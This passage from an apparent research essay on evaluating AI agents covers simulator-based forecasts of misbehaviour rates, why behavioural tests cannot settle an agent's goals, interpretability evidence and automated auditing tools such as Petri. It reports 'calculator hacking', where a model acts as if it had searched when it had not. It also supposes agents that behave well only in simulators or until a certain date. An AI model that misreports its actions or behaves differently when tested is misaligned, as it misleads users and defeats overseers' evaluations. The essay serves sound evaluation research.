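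The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To locate the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue its own conversations from after the release. This made the mix of conversations correct, so any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulated and real surroundings.

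They found that a change in the mix alone would have caused errors of at most about 2.5-fold. Most of the large errors came from the surroundings. In the transportability formula, the weights were roughly right, but the rates they multiplied were wrong.

Coding agents are harder to simulate because a new command needs a new response. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools, and gave it the original run, a matching copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then showed a judge model a real and a simulated continuation and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the imitator had none of these aids, the judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. The 49.5% result shows only that this judge couldn't reliably tell the two apart. Better evidence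 is that GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates in simulated continuations of its own coding runs and in the real ones.

People outside the company can use public conversations instead. Forecasts made with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts made with recent private data.

The argument that realistic simulators are enough depends on results like these. The simulated conversations don't look like tests, the forecasts are often within a small factor of the truth, and many of the errors seem to come from software that engineers can fix. The argument is fairly strong for common behaviour in familiar kinds of conversation.

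Evidence from a simulator is much weaker for rare or hidden behaviour. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million, and that old conversations are little help in predicting what a model will do with new tools. Their main method also simulates only the next reply, while an agent may do harm after dozens of steps. They couldn't safely let an unreleased agent act on live systems, because it might cause the harm they were trying to predict. An agent that misbehaved only after confirming that a payment had really gone through would behave well in any simulator that couldn't fake the confirmation.

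### What behaviour leaves open

Even a perfect simulator would leave doubt about what an agent is aiming for. Let $I$ be the set of interventions that the analyst has tried, and suppose two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ produce every run $\tau$ with the same probability under each of them:

$$P_{\pi_1}(\tau \mid do(i)) = P_{\pi_2}(\tau \mid do(i)) \quad \text{for every } i \in I.$$

The analyst then can't tell the two policies apart by adding more runs of the same experiments. The T-maze log couldn't distinguish reward-followers from floor-followers either, until an intervention separated them. But an intervention can only separate explanations that predict different results for it.

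Agent A in the pick-up room reaches the reward wherever the experimenters put it. But collecting the reward also ends the run, so the agent might be seeking either the reward or the end of the run. Moving the reward can't distinguish these, because the end of the run moves with it. The analyst could add a tile that ends the run without a reward, but the agent has never seen such a tile and may ignore it whichever goal it has. The network may instead contain only a rule for moving closer to a tile of a certain appearance, with nothing that corresponds to either goal.

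Delétang and colleagues ask whether the agent in the grass-and-sand maze "intended to collect the pills", which are the rewards. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, that the reward's location affects where agent B goes. A claim about a goal also implies that the agent would find another route if the usual one were blocked, change course if the reward moved during the run, and give up something else to get it. Testing each of these predictions can exclude some simpler rules that the agent might be following, but no finite number of tests can exclude an exception in an untried case. For example, a coding agent might behave well only until a certain date.

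Access to the network's internals can separate explanations that predict the same behaviour. For example, language models can report that someone inserted text into their replies, and they are also more confident when continuing their own text. Judging by behaviour alone, a single ability to recognise their own writing could explain both. Asvin G. and Lindsey examined the internals and found that the two depend on different mechanisms. Researchers can also change the internals to control things they can't set directly by editing the world, such as whether the model treats its situation as a test.

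Finding information inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it. Asvin G. and Lindsey could read the entropy of a model's output from its internal activity, but altering that activity barely changed the entropy. Altering the model's internal record of how surprising the last token was did change the entropy. An experiment on a network's internals therefore needs the same controls as an experiment on a maze, including a comparison with an irrelevant change of the same size.

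### Who comes up with the hypotheses

In 2021, Delétang and colleagues said the main difficulty of their method was choosing hypotheses and experiments. This takes ingenuity and can be very laborious, and they didn't know how to scale it up through automation. Every experiment in their report depended on a person suspecting the right factor, such as the floor or the nearest wall.

Language models can now do much of this work. In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, an auditor model plays the user and the tools in a conversation with the model under test, and can roll the conversation back to an earlier point to try a different message. Another model scores the result. People still write the initial instructions, but they no longer have to write every message or decide where to branch. In OpsWorld, language models also proposed the replacement actions that made failed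 runs succeed.

It is harder to say how much these tools miss. Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of their simulated conversations would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. They call this limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity, because calculator hacking is only one behaviour and a fairly common one. A search of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour, which is reassuring only to the extent that the audit would have detected them.

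Anything an auditor finds by repeatedly rolling back is only a hunch until new runs confirm it, and the auditor's successive attempts usually differ in several ways at once. Wang and colleagues note a related problem with Petri, where the agent's earlier replies shape what the auditor says next. A difference between two agents' transcripts may therefore come partly from the auditor.

To test whether such a discovery is causal, the analyst has to hold the auditor's messages constant and compare new branches with and without the suspected cause. Software can run that comparison, but someone still has to decide which other explanations it should rule out. If neither the analyst nor the auditing model identifies the floor as a possible cause, their tests will keep moving the reward without isolating the floor's effect.
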